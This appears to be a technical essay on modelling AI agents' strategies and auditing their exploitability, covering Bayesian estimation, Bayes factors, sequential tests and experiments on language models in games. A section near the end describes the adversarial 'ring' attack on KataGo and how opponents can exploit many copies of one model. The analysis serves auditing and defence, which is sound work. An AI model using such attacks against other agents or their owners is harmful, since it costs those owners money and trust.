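Even a consistent method needs informative data. Ganzfried's proof requires the modeller to keep making choices whose outcomes, taken together, distinguish the target's strategy from every other strategy.

A modeller may be unable to learn the target's strategy even if play reaches each of the target's decisions. In the king-and-jack game, the target regularly acts with both cards, but a modeller who folds to every bet cannot work out the betting probability for each card. A modeller who calls only the small bets can, because it knows that half of all hands are jacks. If it sees small bets from jacks in 10% of hands, the target must have bet big with a jack in another 40%.

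A modeller that always plays a best response can also fail to learn part of the target's strategy. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) reduces the second player's sensible strategies in Kuhn poker to two numbers: how often it calls a bet with a queen, and how often it bluffs with a jack after the first player passes. Suppose the first player is the modeller and believes these numbers are 50% and 80%. Its best response is never to open with a bet, because with a king it earns more by waiting for a bluff, and with a jack it expects too many calls. It therefore never observes how the target responds to a bet. If the target calls with a queen only 10% of the time, the modeller should bet with its jacks, and it loses about $0.12 a hand by not doing so. Playing more hands will improve its estimate of the bluffing rate but leave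 its 50% estimate of the calling rate unchanged.

A player can sometimes explore without increasing its expected losses. In Kuhn poker, the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all with an expected loss of 1/18 of a dollar a hand against sensible play. At one end of the range the player never opens with a bet, and at the other it bets with every king and a third of its jacks. Hoehn and colleagues found that the strategies that bet more often led to faster learning. Even with a strategy chosen purely to gather information, the player needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum winnings against one opponent, and several hundred against most others.

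*Using State Estimation for Dynamic Agent Modelling* (Bard, 2008) describes a worse failure, the "folding trap". After an opponent's lucky run of cards, a program that only counts may estimate that the opponent always wins when the cards are shown. It then folds every time and never observes the hands that would correct the estimate. A model that includes the deck rules out this estimate, because nobody can hold the winning card in every hand.

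Nguyen and colleagues can guarantee good replies in the long run if the modeller keeps trying all its own actions, but this exploration hurts its results. For their method that works without a library of known strategies, adding 10% random play raised average regret from 0.49 to 1.4 over 4,680 hands of Leduc against opponents whose action probabilities were drawn at random. The exploring modeller did worse than if it had assumed that the opponent played at random. A rival agent would have little reason to accept these losses, but an auditor with a separate test market could explore without losing anyone's money.

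Their guarantee holds even if the modeller never finds the one true strategy. They call two strategies observationally equivalent if no way of playing would let the modeller tell them apart. As long as the modeller sees its own payoffs, equivalent strategies always give it the same payoffs and have the same best responses, so a player can ignore the difference. An auditor may still care, because two such strategies could lead to different results for the target's owner.

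### Larger games and more opponents

Nguyen and colleagues also tested negotiation in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few items with at most three proposals, and neither learns how much the other values them. The larger version has only two items of each kind, yet the second player can face 59,130 different situations. In that version, Ganzfried's method had not finished some of its calculations after six days. The new methods were much faster, partly because one of them ignores situations that no observed play could have reached. With 100 observed plays per situation, that method reduced regret to between 0.02 and 0.06. If the target moves second in the larger version, collecting that many plays takes almost six million negotiations, and the target's strategy must stay the same throughout.

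A library of typical negotiating styles reduces the data needed to one play per situation or fewer. But when no mixture of those styles matched the target agent's strategy, methods that used the library did no better than assuming random play.

Inference is also harder with more opponents. Ganzfried and colleagues tested an agent that models opponents by sampling strategies from a prior. It played three-player Kuhn poker against ten student programs and three equilibrium strategies. With priors centred on equilibrium play, the agent came first and won 0.048 chips a hand, against 0.037 for the best equilibrium strategy. With every pseudo-count set to 2, it lost 0.054 chips a hand and came second to last. It used only ten samples per opponent and position, and ten draws from such a broad prior may not include any strategy close to competent play.

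Ganzfried's concave search doesn't extend to games with several opponents. When two opponents' strategies are unknown, the likelihood contains products of their probabilities, so the search may stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

### The hidden cards of an AI agent

Ganzfried and Sun suggest that in an advertising auction, a bidder's private valuation is like the card and its bid is like the bet. Nguyen and colleagues note that an agent may reject an offer because of its private valuation or its negotiating strategy. Language-model agents have several kinds of private information.

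| Hidden from a trading partner | Example | When it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instructions (the prompt) | The lowest price the agent may accept | When the owner edits them |
| Current goal | The owner needs cash by Friday | From one sale to the next |
| Memory | Notes on an earlier dispute with this buyer | After every dealing |
| Private messages | A better offer from someone else | During a dealing |

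A hidden instruction that never changes causes little trouble, because the modeller can treat it as part of the agent's strategy. The modeller's counts then describe the agent and the instruction together. Hidden information that changes between interactions is more like a new private card in each hand of poker. Bard points out that when an agent acts at random, has hidden information and can also change its behaviour, an observer struggles to tell which of these explains a given action.

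A poker player can sum over hidden cards because they know which cards are in the deck and how likely each one is. Nobody has such a list for the prompts or memories another agent might have. Suppose a selling agent accepts $40 for four items out of ten and refuses it for the other six. Its owner may have set a $50 minimum for only those six, or the agent may give in at random despite a $50 minimum on all ten. A buyer who sees only offers and replies cannot tell which is true and doesn't need to know. The difference matters to an auditor checking whether buyers are exploiting the agent, because in the second case the agent sold four items below its owner's minimum.

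If the auditor later obtains the prompt, memory and messages for a dealing, it can go back to counting, as with a revealed poker hand. But if owners choose which records to hand over, the sample may be as misleading as the jacks that a poker player sees only after calling. The player can correct for this because it knows how often it called each size of bet, whereas the auditor may not know how the owners chose.

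## When does a posterior justify calling an agent exploitable?

Suppose a target plays rock 24 times, paper 20 times and scissors 16 times in 60 rounds. If these frequencies hold, always playing paper would win an average of (24 − 16)/60, or 0.13, per round. A rival has good reason to try it, since it loses nothing on average if the target is really an equilibrium player. The main danger is that the rival becomes predictable. Ganzfried and Sun cite earlier poker research which found that a full best response to an estimated strategy can itself be highly exploitable.

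An auditor who reports the target as exploitable takes a different risk. If the report is wrong, the owner may withdraw a sound agent, or the platform may suspend it. Before reporting, the auditor needs to know how often a sound agent would produce a similar record.

### Why a perfect player looks exploitable

Exploitability is the maximum of several payoffs that are each linear in the agent's strategy, so it is a convex function. This means the exploitability of an average of strategies is never higher than the average of their exploitabilities. Since observed frequencies equal the true probabilities on average, the exploitability computed from them is, on average, either correct or too high.

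The bias is largest for an equilibrium player, whose true exploitability is 0. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a paper on game-playing algorithms, notes that exploitability is never negative, so any error in the estimate for such a player is an overestimate. In rock-paper-scissors, the average estimate for an equilibrium player after n rounds is about 0.85/√n, which is 0.11 after 60 rounds, 0.03 after 600 and 0.01 after 6,000. After 60 rounds, about a third of equilibrium players would look at least as exploitable as the target, which played 24 rocks, 20 papers and 16 scissors.

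Using the whole posterior does not remove the problem. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean strategy for this target has an exploitability of 0.13, but the average exploitability over the posterior is about 0.15. The prior also strongly favours exploitable strategies. For small ε, it gives a probability of only 3ε² to strategies with an exploitability of ε or less, so the auditor starts out 97% sure that the target's exploitability is above 0.1. After the 60 rounds, that probability is about 70%, which may sound incriminating even though the record has lowered it.

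Under a Dirichlet prior, the posterior probability that an agent is at least slightly exploitable is always 100%, however much data is collected. The Dirichlet distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any single strategy, including the equilibrium. To be able to clear an agent, an auditor has to either treat equilibrium play as a separate hypothesis or test whether exploitability exceeds some positive amount.

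### Weighing one strategy against all the others

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed record. Let the null hypothesis be that the target plays each action a third of the time. The alternative is that it plays some unknown fixed strategy, with a uniform Dirichlet prior over the possibilities. For R rocks, P papers and S scissors in n rounds, the factor against the null is

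BF = [2 · R! · P! · S! / (n + 2)!] ÷ (1/3)ⁿ

The bracket is the probability of that particular run of actions, averaged over the uniform prior. For a general Dirichlet prior with pseudo-counts α and a null strategy θ₀, Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give the factor as B(α + counts) / B(α), divided by the probability of the run under θ₀. B of a list is the product of the gamma functions of its entries, divided by the gamma function of their sum.

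The table gives the factor for three records under two priors. Values below 1 favour the equilibrium.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform prior (1, 1, 1) | Prior centred on equilibrium (20, 20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 20, 16 | 0.085 | 0.75 |
| 30, 18, 12 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 21 | 29 |

With the uniform prior, the first record favours equilibrium play by about 12 to 1, even though the gain estimated from its frequencies was 0.13 a round. This is because most strategies under that prior are very lopsided and would rarely produce such even counts. The second record, which earlier made paper the obvious reply, counts against equilibrium play by only 2.2 to 1. An ordinary chi-squared test of how far the counts are from the expected 20 each gives it a p-value of 0.015, which many auditors would call significant. The same proportions over 100 rounds would give odds of 21 to 1 against equilibrium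 play.

Lindon and Malek suggest centring the prior on the null when only small departures are likely. This prior gives more weight to subtle weaknesses, so the first record is only weak evidence for equilibrium play, at 1.3 to 1 (right-hand column). An auditor should therefore choose the prior before seeing the record and report it with the result.

The posterior odds that an agent departs from equilibrium are the Bayes factor multiplied by the prior odds, so the Bayes factor alone doesn't give the probability. If one agent in 20 departs from equilibrium, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and a Bayes factor of 21 raises them to 21 to 19, or a probability of about 53%.

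### Looking after every round

A platform would want to check its agents continuously and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary tests don't allow this. A chi-squared test with a 5% threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 5% if the auditor runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor repeats the test after every round and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the auditor will eventually flag any innocent agent.

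The Bayes factor doesn't have this defect, and the reason is easiest to see when the auditor computes it one round at a time. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, do so for players who agree on mixed strategies, watch one another's actions and permanently punish anyone who seems to have broken the agreement. The factor starts at 1. Each round multiplies it by

(forecast probability of the action played) / (its probability under the null)

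After t rounds, the forecast for an action that has occurred c times is (c + 1)/(t + 3), as in the earlier Dirichlet update. Multiplying all the rounds together gives exactly the Bayes factor above.

Suppose the first action was rock. The forecast for another rock is 2/4, so a second rock multiplies the factor by (2/4)/(1/3) = 1.5. Paper or scissors multiplies it by (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. If the target is an equilibrium player, the average multiplier is 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 1. The average is 1 in every round because the forecast probabilities add to 1, so the factor behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null at fair odds.

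An auditor who raises an alarm as soon as the factor reaches 1/u has a false-alarm rate of at most u, however often they look. Lindon and Malek show this using Ville's inequality. The factor starts at 1, and under the null hypothesis its average value when the auditor stops cannot exceed 1. The cases that reach 1/u contribute at least 1/u times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most u. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is 20.

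They developed the sequential test for online experiments, where engineers check, for example, that software is assigning users to groups in the intended proportions. When they simulated data for which the null hypothesis was true, stopping at the first chi-squared p-value below 0.05 produced 654 false rejections, while the sequential test produced 37.

The guarantee depends on making each forecast before seeing the action. Balsubramani (2026), in *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts*, warns that the guarantee can fail by orders of magnitude if the analyst fits the alternative to the data used to test it. With counts of 24, 20 and 16, an auditor who used the observed frequencies as the alternative would find evidence of 2.2 to 1 against equilibrium play, instead of 12 to 1 in its favour. With counts of 30, 18 and 12, the same mistake would turn evidence of 2.2 to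 1 against equilibrium play into 63 to 1.

### How quickly evidence builds up

If the target's true strategy θ differs from the null θ₀, Lindon and Malek prove that the logarithm of the Bayes factor, divided by the number of rounds, approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σⱼ θⱼ log(θⱼ / θ₀ⱼ)

This is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one of the target's actions provides for θ over θ₀. The forecasts approach the true probabilities as the counts grow, so each round eventually provides about as much evidence as if the auditor had known θ from the start.

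For a target that plays (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), D is 0.069, so in the long run each round multiplies the evidence by about 1.07. If the target's moves matched those frequencies over 100 rounds, an auditor who knew the probabilities in advance would have evidence of nearly 1,000 to 1. The actual factor is 21, because the auditor had to learn the probabilities during play and its early forecasts were poor.

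Small weaknesses take far longer to detect. Near the equilibrium, D shrinks with the square of the departure, so halving the departure roughly quadruples the rounds needed. If the target's true probabilities were 24/60, 20/60 and 16/60, its exploitability would be 0.13, but it would typically take about 640 rounds for the odds against equilibrium play to reach 20 to 1. The 60 rounds favoured equilibrium play by 12 to 1, but they do not rule out a weakness of this size.

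### An alarm for weaknesses that matter

With enough data, a test for equilibrium play will reject any agent that departs from equilibrium, even if the departure is harmless. Few real agents randomise perfectly, so an auditor who waits long enough could call nearly all of them exploitable. The auditor should instead set a tolerance in advance, based on how much loss would justify action, and check whether the agent's exploitability exceeds it.

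Lindon and Malek's test can answer this if the auditor runs it against every possible null strategy instead of only one. The strategies that it has not rejected form a confidence set:

C = {θ : BF against θ < 1/u}

With probability at least 1 − u, this set contains the target's true strategy after every round. The auditor can then compute the lowest exploitability of any strategy in the set and raise an alarm only if it exceeds the tolerance. If the target's true exploitability is within the tolerance, an alarm can happen only when the set has missed the true strategy, so the false-alarm rate is still at most u. The calculation is manageable because the set and the exploitability function are both convex, so any local minimum is global.

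For example, the equilibrium lies just outside the 95% confidence set for the record of 50 rocks, 30 papers and 20 scissors, but the strategies inside the set have exploitabilities from about 0.001 to 0.56. So the auditor can say that the target is not playing the equilibrium strategy, but cannot yet say that anyone could win a meaningful amount from it.

More rounds in the same proportions, which correspond to an exploitability of 0.3, would eventually support a stronger claim:

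| Claim about the target's exploitability | Approximate rounds needed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| More than 0 | 100 |
| More than 0.05 | 160 |
| More than 0.1 | 260 |
| More than 0.2 | 1,200 |

The auditor can also report that an agent passed if even the most exploitable strategy in the set is within the tolerance. For an equilibrium player and a tolerance of 0.1, this takes about 1,200 rounds. If the set justifies neither a pass nor a finding of exploitability, the auditor should report that the record is inconclusive.

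Capitaine and colleagues also deliberately ignore small departures. They show that if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a player's probabilities stay within a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) of ε from the agreed ones, the player gains at most ε on average by cheating. They therefore guarantee detection within a finite average time only for larger departures, and only when the player switches to another fixed strategy. The confidence set also assumes that the target's strategy is fixed. If sets from different times have no strategy in common, the target's probabilities have probably changed.

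When the auditor keeps a separate Dirichlet for each situation, the overall Bayes factor is the product of the factors from each situation. This product can hide a weakness that appears in only one situation. For example, a factor of 21 in one situation and 1/12 in another multiply to 1.75. If the auditor suspects that an agent is weak in only a few situations, testing each situation separately and correcting for the number of tests works better.

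### Testing many agents

Suppose a platform monitors 200 sound agents and raises an alarm whenever an agent's factor reaches 20. Each agent has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the platform could expect as many as ten false alarms. The simplest correction is to multiply the threshold by the number of agents, which raises it from 20 to 4,000 and makes the chance of even one false alarm at most 5%. Capitaine and colleagues use this correction because, in their setting, a single false alarm ends cooperation for everyone.

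This takes relatively few extra rounds, because evidence grows exponentially. For a target with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, the evidence reaches 20 after 100 rounds and 4,000 after about 185.

A platform that only wants a list of agents to investigate can use a looser standard. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms. Applied to N agents, its rule ranks them by evidence and flags the top k, where k is the largest number for which each of those agents has a factor of at least N/(k × α). This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. With 200 agents and α = 0.05, flagging one agent still requires a factor of 4,000, but flagging ten requires only 400 for each. A target with the same frequencies as before reaches 400 in about 150 rounds.

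Gauthier and colleagues' proof does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful when the agents trade in the same market. To allow a tolerance, the platform can apply the rule to each agent's smallest Bayes factor against any strategy within the tolerance.

An auditor with records of many agents might prefer to look for those that differ from the rest. A single fixed strategy is a poor null hypothesis for this, because sound agents also differ from one another. Balsubramani found the same problem in gene-activity counts from human cells. In tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate, a null hypothesis with fixed probabilities typically gave a rate of about 17%. Letting the probabilities vary between samples according to a Dirichlet distribution reduced the rate to 4.6%.

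The problem gets worse as records get longer. If a Dirichlet with pseudo-counts totalling 100 describes the variation between agents, the variance of their action counts over 1,000 rounds is almost 11 times what it would be under a fixed null. A Dirichlet null corrects for this, but it tests only whether an agent is unusual. An unusual agent may not be exploitable, and if most agents on a platform run on the same language model, they may share a weakness that the test misses because it is common.

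### Choosing a null outside rock-paper-scissors

In two-player Kuhn poker, the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, none of which is exploitable. A test against one of them would eventually wrongly flag a player who used another. The alarm based on a tolerance avoids this problem because it doesn't require the auditor to choose an equilibrium.

To compute a target's exploitability exactly, an auditor must find a best response, which Timbers and colleagues note is intractable in large games. Poker researchers instead use a limited search for a good reply, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A lower bound is enough to justify calling an agent exploitable if it exceeds the tolerance. The auditor can use old records to find a promising reply, then play it against the target in new rounds. If the reply's average winnings are reliably above the value of the game plus the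 tolerance, the target is exploitable by at least the tolerance, even if a better reply exists. If the reply fails, the target may still be exploitable.

Games that are not zero-sum have no single value to compare with, and the auditor may not know which equilibrium the players are supposed to be in. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, treat the players' observed frequencies as their strategies and use a sample size fixed in advance to test whether anyone could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. For concave potential games, *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) checks whether a set of conditions implied by equilibrium play has a solution, and bounds the false-alarm rate when observations are noisy.

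Gauthier and colleagues' test allows continuous checking. It scales payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and asks whether a player would have earned more by always taking some other action a′. In each round, it computes

X = (payoff received) − (payoff a′ would have earned)

and multiplies a running total by 1 − λX, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, no alternative action does better on average, so the mean of X is at least 0 and the total cannot grow on average. The threshold then works as it does for the Bayes factor. Nobody needs to know the equilibrium strategies, and adding ε to X allows for a tolerance of ε.

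The test needs a specified minimum gain, because smaller gains take longer to detect. If the alternative would have earned exactly 0.1 more in every round, the total could reach 20 in 32 rounds at the largest bet. With a gain of 0.001, reaching 20 would take about 3,000 rounds. When payoffs vary at random, Gauthier and colleagues' upper bound on the average detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain. The test can also raise fewer false alarms than allowed. In 300 simulated runs of 4,000 rounds with equilibrium play, it raised three, a rate of 1%, although Gauthier and colleagues had allowed 20%.

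To find out whether a target agent is exploitable, an auditor should test whether its counterparty could have done better by playing differently. Suppose the target always plays rock against a counterparty that always plays scissors. The target wins every round, so a test of its own alternatives finds no improvement. Testing the counterparty's alternatives reveals the weakness, because paper would have won every time. Outside zero-sum games, the auditor would also have to show that the target's deals are bad for its owner, since a change that benefits the counterparty might benefit the owner too.

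In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff of an action nobody took is easy to look up. In a negotiation, a different offer might have led to a different reply, which the record does not contain. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining such payoffs may require a model of the environment. An auditor who can run test negotiations can try the other offer, but one who has only the trading record must model how the other side would have replied.

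## Do AI agents play steadily enough, and would ordinary play show their weaknesses?

All the tests so far assume that a target uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same situation. A language model turns its input text into a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and software draws from those probabilities. The assumption therefore holds when the model, settings and input are the same, because each reply is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. But the input includes the owner's instructions, the layout of the offer and anything the agent remembers, and a modeller usually sees only part of it.

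### Even frequencies that hide predictable play

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player looks the same as one that simply picks each move equally often. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) therefore changed the payoffs for its language models so that the equilibrium was to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a two-action game with a similar property. Each cell in the payoff table gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize.

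| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because k doesn't affect Column's payoffs, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

Six models made each decision in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. Three were commercial models, but not their makers' strongest, and three had downloadable weights. All six wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Foster also ran a version in which they could request a random number. To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, then used one half to choose the opponent's best action and the other to calculate that action's payoff. This avoids the upward bias that comes from fitting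 and testing on the same data.

| Model | Plays Top at k = 8, no tool | Uses the tool as Row at k = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 98% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 1% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 92% | 56% | 14% |

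The gains are relative to the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k. The opponent needed only five replies per prompt to find the gains against the three commercial models. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

The models knew the theory. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies in full, and all 16 computed the equilibrium correctly and then gave a reason for picking one action. In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use. Haiku and Gemini chose one letter every time when asked to choose it with probability two thirds. With the random-number tool, all six models came close to the requested probabilities.

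At k = 2, Row's overall share of Top was almost exactly one half for every model, as in equilibrium, but only because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. A modeller using a single pair of counters would have found strong evidence of equilibrium play, but could have predicted almost every move by keeping separate counters for each listing order.

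### When the agent sees earlier rounds

Most deployed agents keep some record of past dealings. Foster tested the effect of such a record in the task with stated probabilities by having each model make ten decisions in a row while seeing its earlier choices. When the target was 50-50, five of the six models reached shares between 49% and 55%, but they switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas only about 12 would with fair coin tosses. The task had no opponent, so the models might not alternate in a real contest. If they did, a modeller that kept separate counts of what followed each action would notice within a few rounds.

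In a contest, the agent can also react to what the other player does. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied how language models form beliefs about opponents and act on them, using two-action matrix games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker and a hidden-identity word game. In the matrix games, the language model was the one modelling its opponent. It saw the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history, and the opponent played a fixed strategy drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal activations the researchers could read.

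A linear readout of those activations estimated the opponent's strategy better than the models' stated estimates did. But the models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, they earned less than a best response to the readout would have. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The commercial model GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed this gap in games with two actions, but when the researchers added a third action, a best response to its own stated belief would have earned more than its actual play in 28% of trials.

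These failures also affect how exploitable such an agent appears. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was the action labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was B. Swapping the order of the labels showed that Llama favoured the letter itself, not the first position, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly lacked this bias. Foster's newer models also reasoned in writing, and they followed the listing order mainly when the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either action. Written reasoning therefore seems to reduce arbitrary habits where one action is clearly better, but not where the choice is close. Habits in close choices matter because agents in equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they mix.

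Reactions may also change as a game goes on. In one test, the prompt described two possible opponents with known action probabilities, so each action should have shifted the odds between them by a fixed factor. Llama's internal estimates shifted by about the right amount at first but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a slower decline. Such an agent might react to the same move differently in round 2 and round 20, and counts that ignore the round number would average the two reactions.

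Changing the wording affected beliefs less than actions. Sobotka and colleagues rewrote the matrix games as decisions by a chief executive and found the same overall pattern, although the smaller models became substantially worse at estimating the opponent's strategy.

### Recognising strategies from ten rounds

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise whole strategies instead of estimating action probabilities. Their main game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated players that followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat (copy the other player's last move), and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that went well and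 otherwise switch). The network identified about 94% of simulated players correctly when 5% of their moves were random mistakes. The researchers then applied it to language models, keeping only labels that it assigned a probability above 90%.

The models date from 2024, so the results are now historical. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%, and for GPT-4o, at 34.1%. Mistral Large's labels were spread fairly evenly over all four rules. But the paper is inconsistent on important points. Its conclusion says Llama often defaults to always defecting. Its main results find most defection in Arabic and Vietnamese prompts, while an appendix finds most in English and describes Vietnamese as the most cooperative language. The direction of any language effect in this game is therefore unclear.

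A separate experiment, in which three players could contribute to a shared pot, gives clearer evidence that prompts matter. When the prompt gave the agents a selfish personality, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large contributed in at most about 2% of decisions. With a cooperative personality, contribution rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese, though Mistral's rate hardly changed between the two languages. Someone who had studied one of these models under one owner's prompt could have been badly wrong about how it would play under another owner's prompt.

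### Poker

Poker provides much longer records. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of two-player Texas hold'em among ten models available in February 2026, with about 180,000 hands per model. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 95. The models also differed clearly in how often they folded to an opening raise, with GPT-5.2 folding 8% of the time, GPT-5 mini 21% and Gemini 3 Pro 44%.

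Samples this large make the averages very precise, but the averages don't describe fixed strategies. The prompt told each model to play near equilibrium and deviate to exploit its opponent. Each model also saw every earlier hand in a 100-hand session, including the cards of players who had folded. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not measure exploitability, and win rates don't measure it either. Grok 4 finished third overall, yet it beat only three of its nine opponents and made much of its profit by beating weaker models by large margins.

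In *Poker Arena* (2026), a Claude model won the most chips of seven models over 1,000 hands but came fifth on the average of nine skill scores. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others performed far below a near-equilibrium program. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results don't establish how well the best current ones play. Added software can also affect how well a model plays. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a bare prompt and then with software that looked up relevant poker advice at each decision. It reports that language models can reach expert level with this software, without further training.

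### Pooling counts across copies of a model

Thousands of owners may deploy the same language model, whereas a poker player meets each human opponent separately. In Foster's game without the tool, two copies of a model playing as Row with the same prompt chose the same action at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini at k = 4. In equilibrium they would agree half the time. A modeller can therefore learn about one deployment from others.

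A hierarchical prior does this by extending the earlier method of fitting a Dirichlet prior to similar agents. The modeller also treats the mean and total pseudo-count, A, of that prior as uncertain, and updates both using records from every deployment.

Suppose selling agents built on one model accept low offers 30% of the time on average, and a new one accepts eight of its first ten low offers. If the acceptance rates of earlier deployments had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the variance formula gives A = 83, and the forecast chance that the new agent accepts the next low offer is 35%. If the standard deviation was 20 points, A is about 4 and the forecast is 65%. The less earlier deployments varied, the more the modeller should rely on them to predict the new agent.

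In Foster's results, Gemma 4 without the tool played Top 99.7% of the time at k = 8 whatever the prompt's layout, so a modeller could predict a new copy's move before seeing it play. At k = 2, its move depended entirely on the layout. If the modeller can't see the layout, the copies seem to split evenly into those that always play Top and those that never do, and A falls to almost 0. The modeller then can't use the pooled data to predict a new copy's first move, but can learn from it that one observation of a copy is enough to predict its later moves, as long as its prompt stays the same.

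Several hidden features of a deployment widen this spread:

- **Settings.** When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, raising its temperature (a setting that makes output more random) from 0.25 to 1.25 increased the average share of its less common action from 9% to 31%.
- **Tools.** Access to random numbers made Haiku nearly unexploitable in Foster's game, while Gemma 4 hardly used the tool when k was 4 or 8.
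- **Memory.** Two copies that start out identical will have different inputs after their first dealings.
- **Updates.** An owner who replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.2 in the poker tournament would have cut the agent's folding rate from 21% to 8%, and opponents' counts would have been out of date at once.

The modeller can keep separate counts for features it can observe, and can use methods for tracking change if it suspects an update. Pooling also increases the risk to owners because, as Foster points out, an opponent who learns to exploit one agent may be able to exploit others that use the same model with similar prompts.

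### Weaknesses that ordinary games never reach

So far, the weaknesses have appeared in common situations. The best-known counterexample is in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played badly enough by normal standards that amateurs could beat it.

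The attacker's most effective method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Strong players rarely create such positions, so KataGo had seen few in training, and a record of its normal games would have contained little evidence of the weakness. The attacker found the weakness by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Human experts then learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

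In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Ordinary play may reveal little about an agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent loses whenever play reaches a certain kind of position, which happens in one ordinary game in 100,000. A record of 10,000 games then has about a 90% chance of containing no example. From a record with no examples, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that such positions arise in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary games. But this limits only how often ordinary opponents reach them, and an opponent who can steer every game there will win every game.

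More data from the same opponents may not help either. If the modeller always cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, three of the four rules that Huynh and colleagues tried to recognise produce exactly the same record. The modeller can tell them apart by defecting once and then returning to cooperation.

| Target's rule | While the modeller cooperates | One round after the modeller defects | Two rounds after |
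|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The difference matters for exploitability. Suppose each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5. A modeller who always defects averages 5 a round against a target that always cooperates, 3 against win-stay, lose-shift, and barely more than 1 against tit for tat. Only the first target is worth exploiting this way, and ten thousand rounds of mutual cooperation wouldn't distinguish it from the other two.

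### When to watch and when to test

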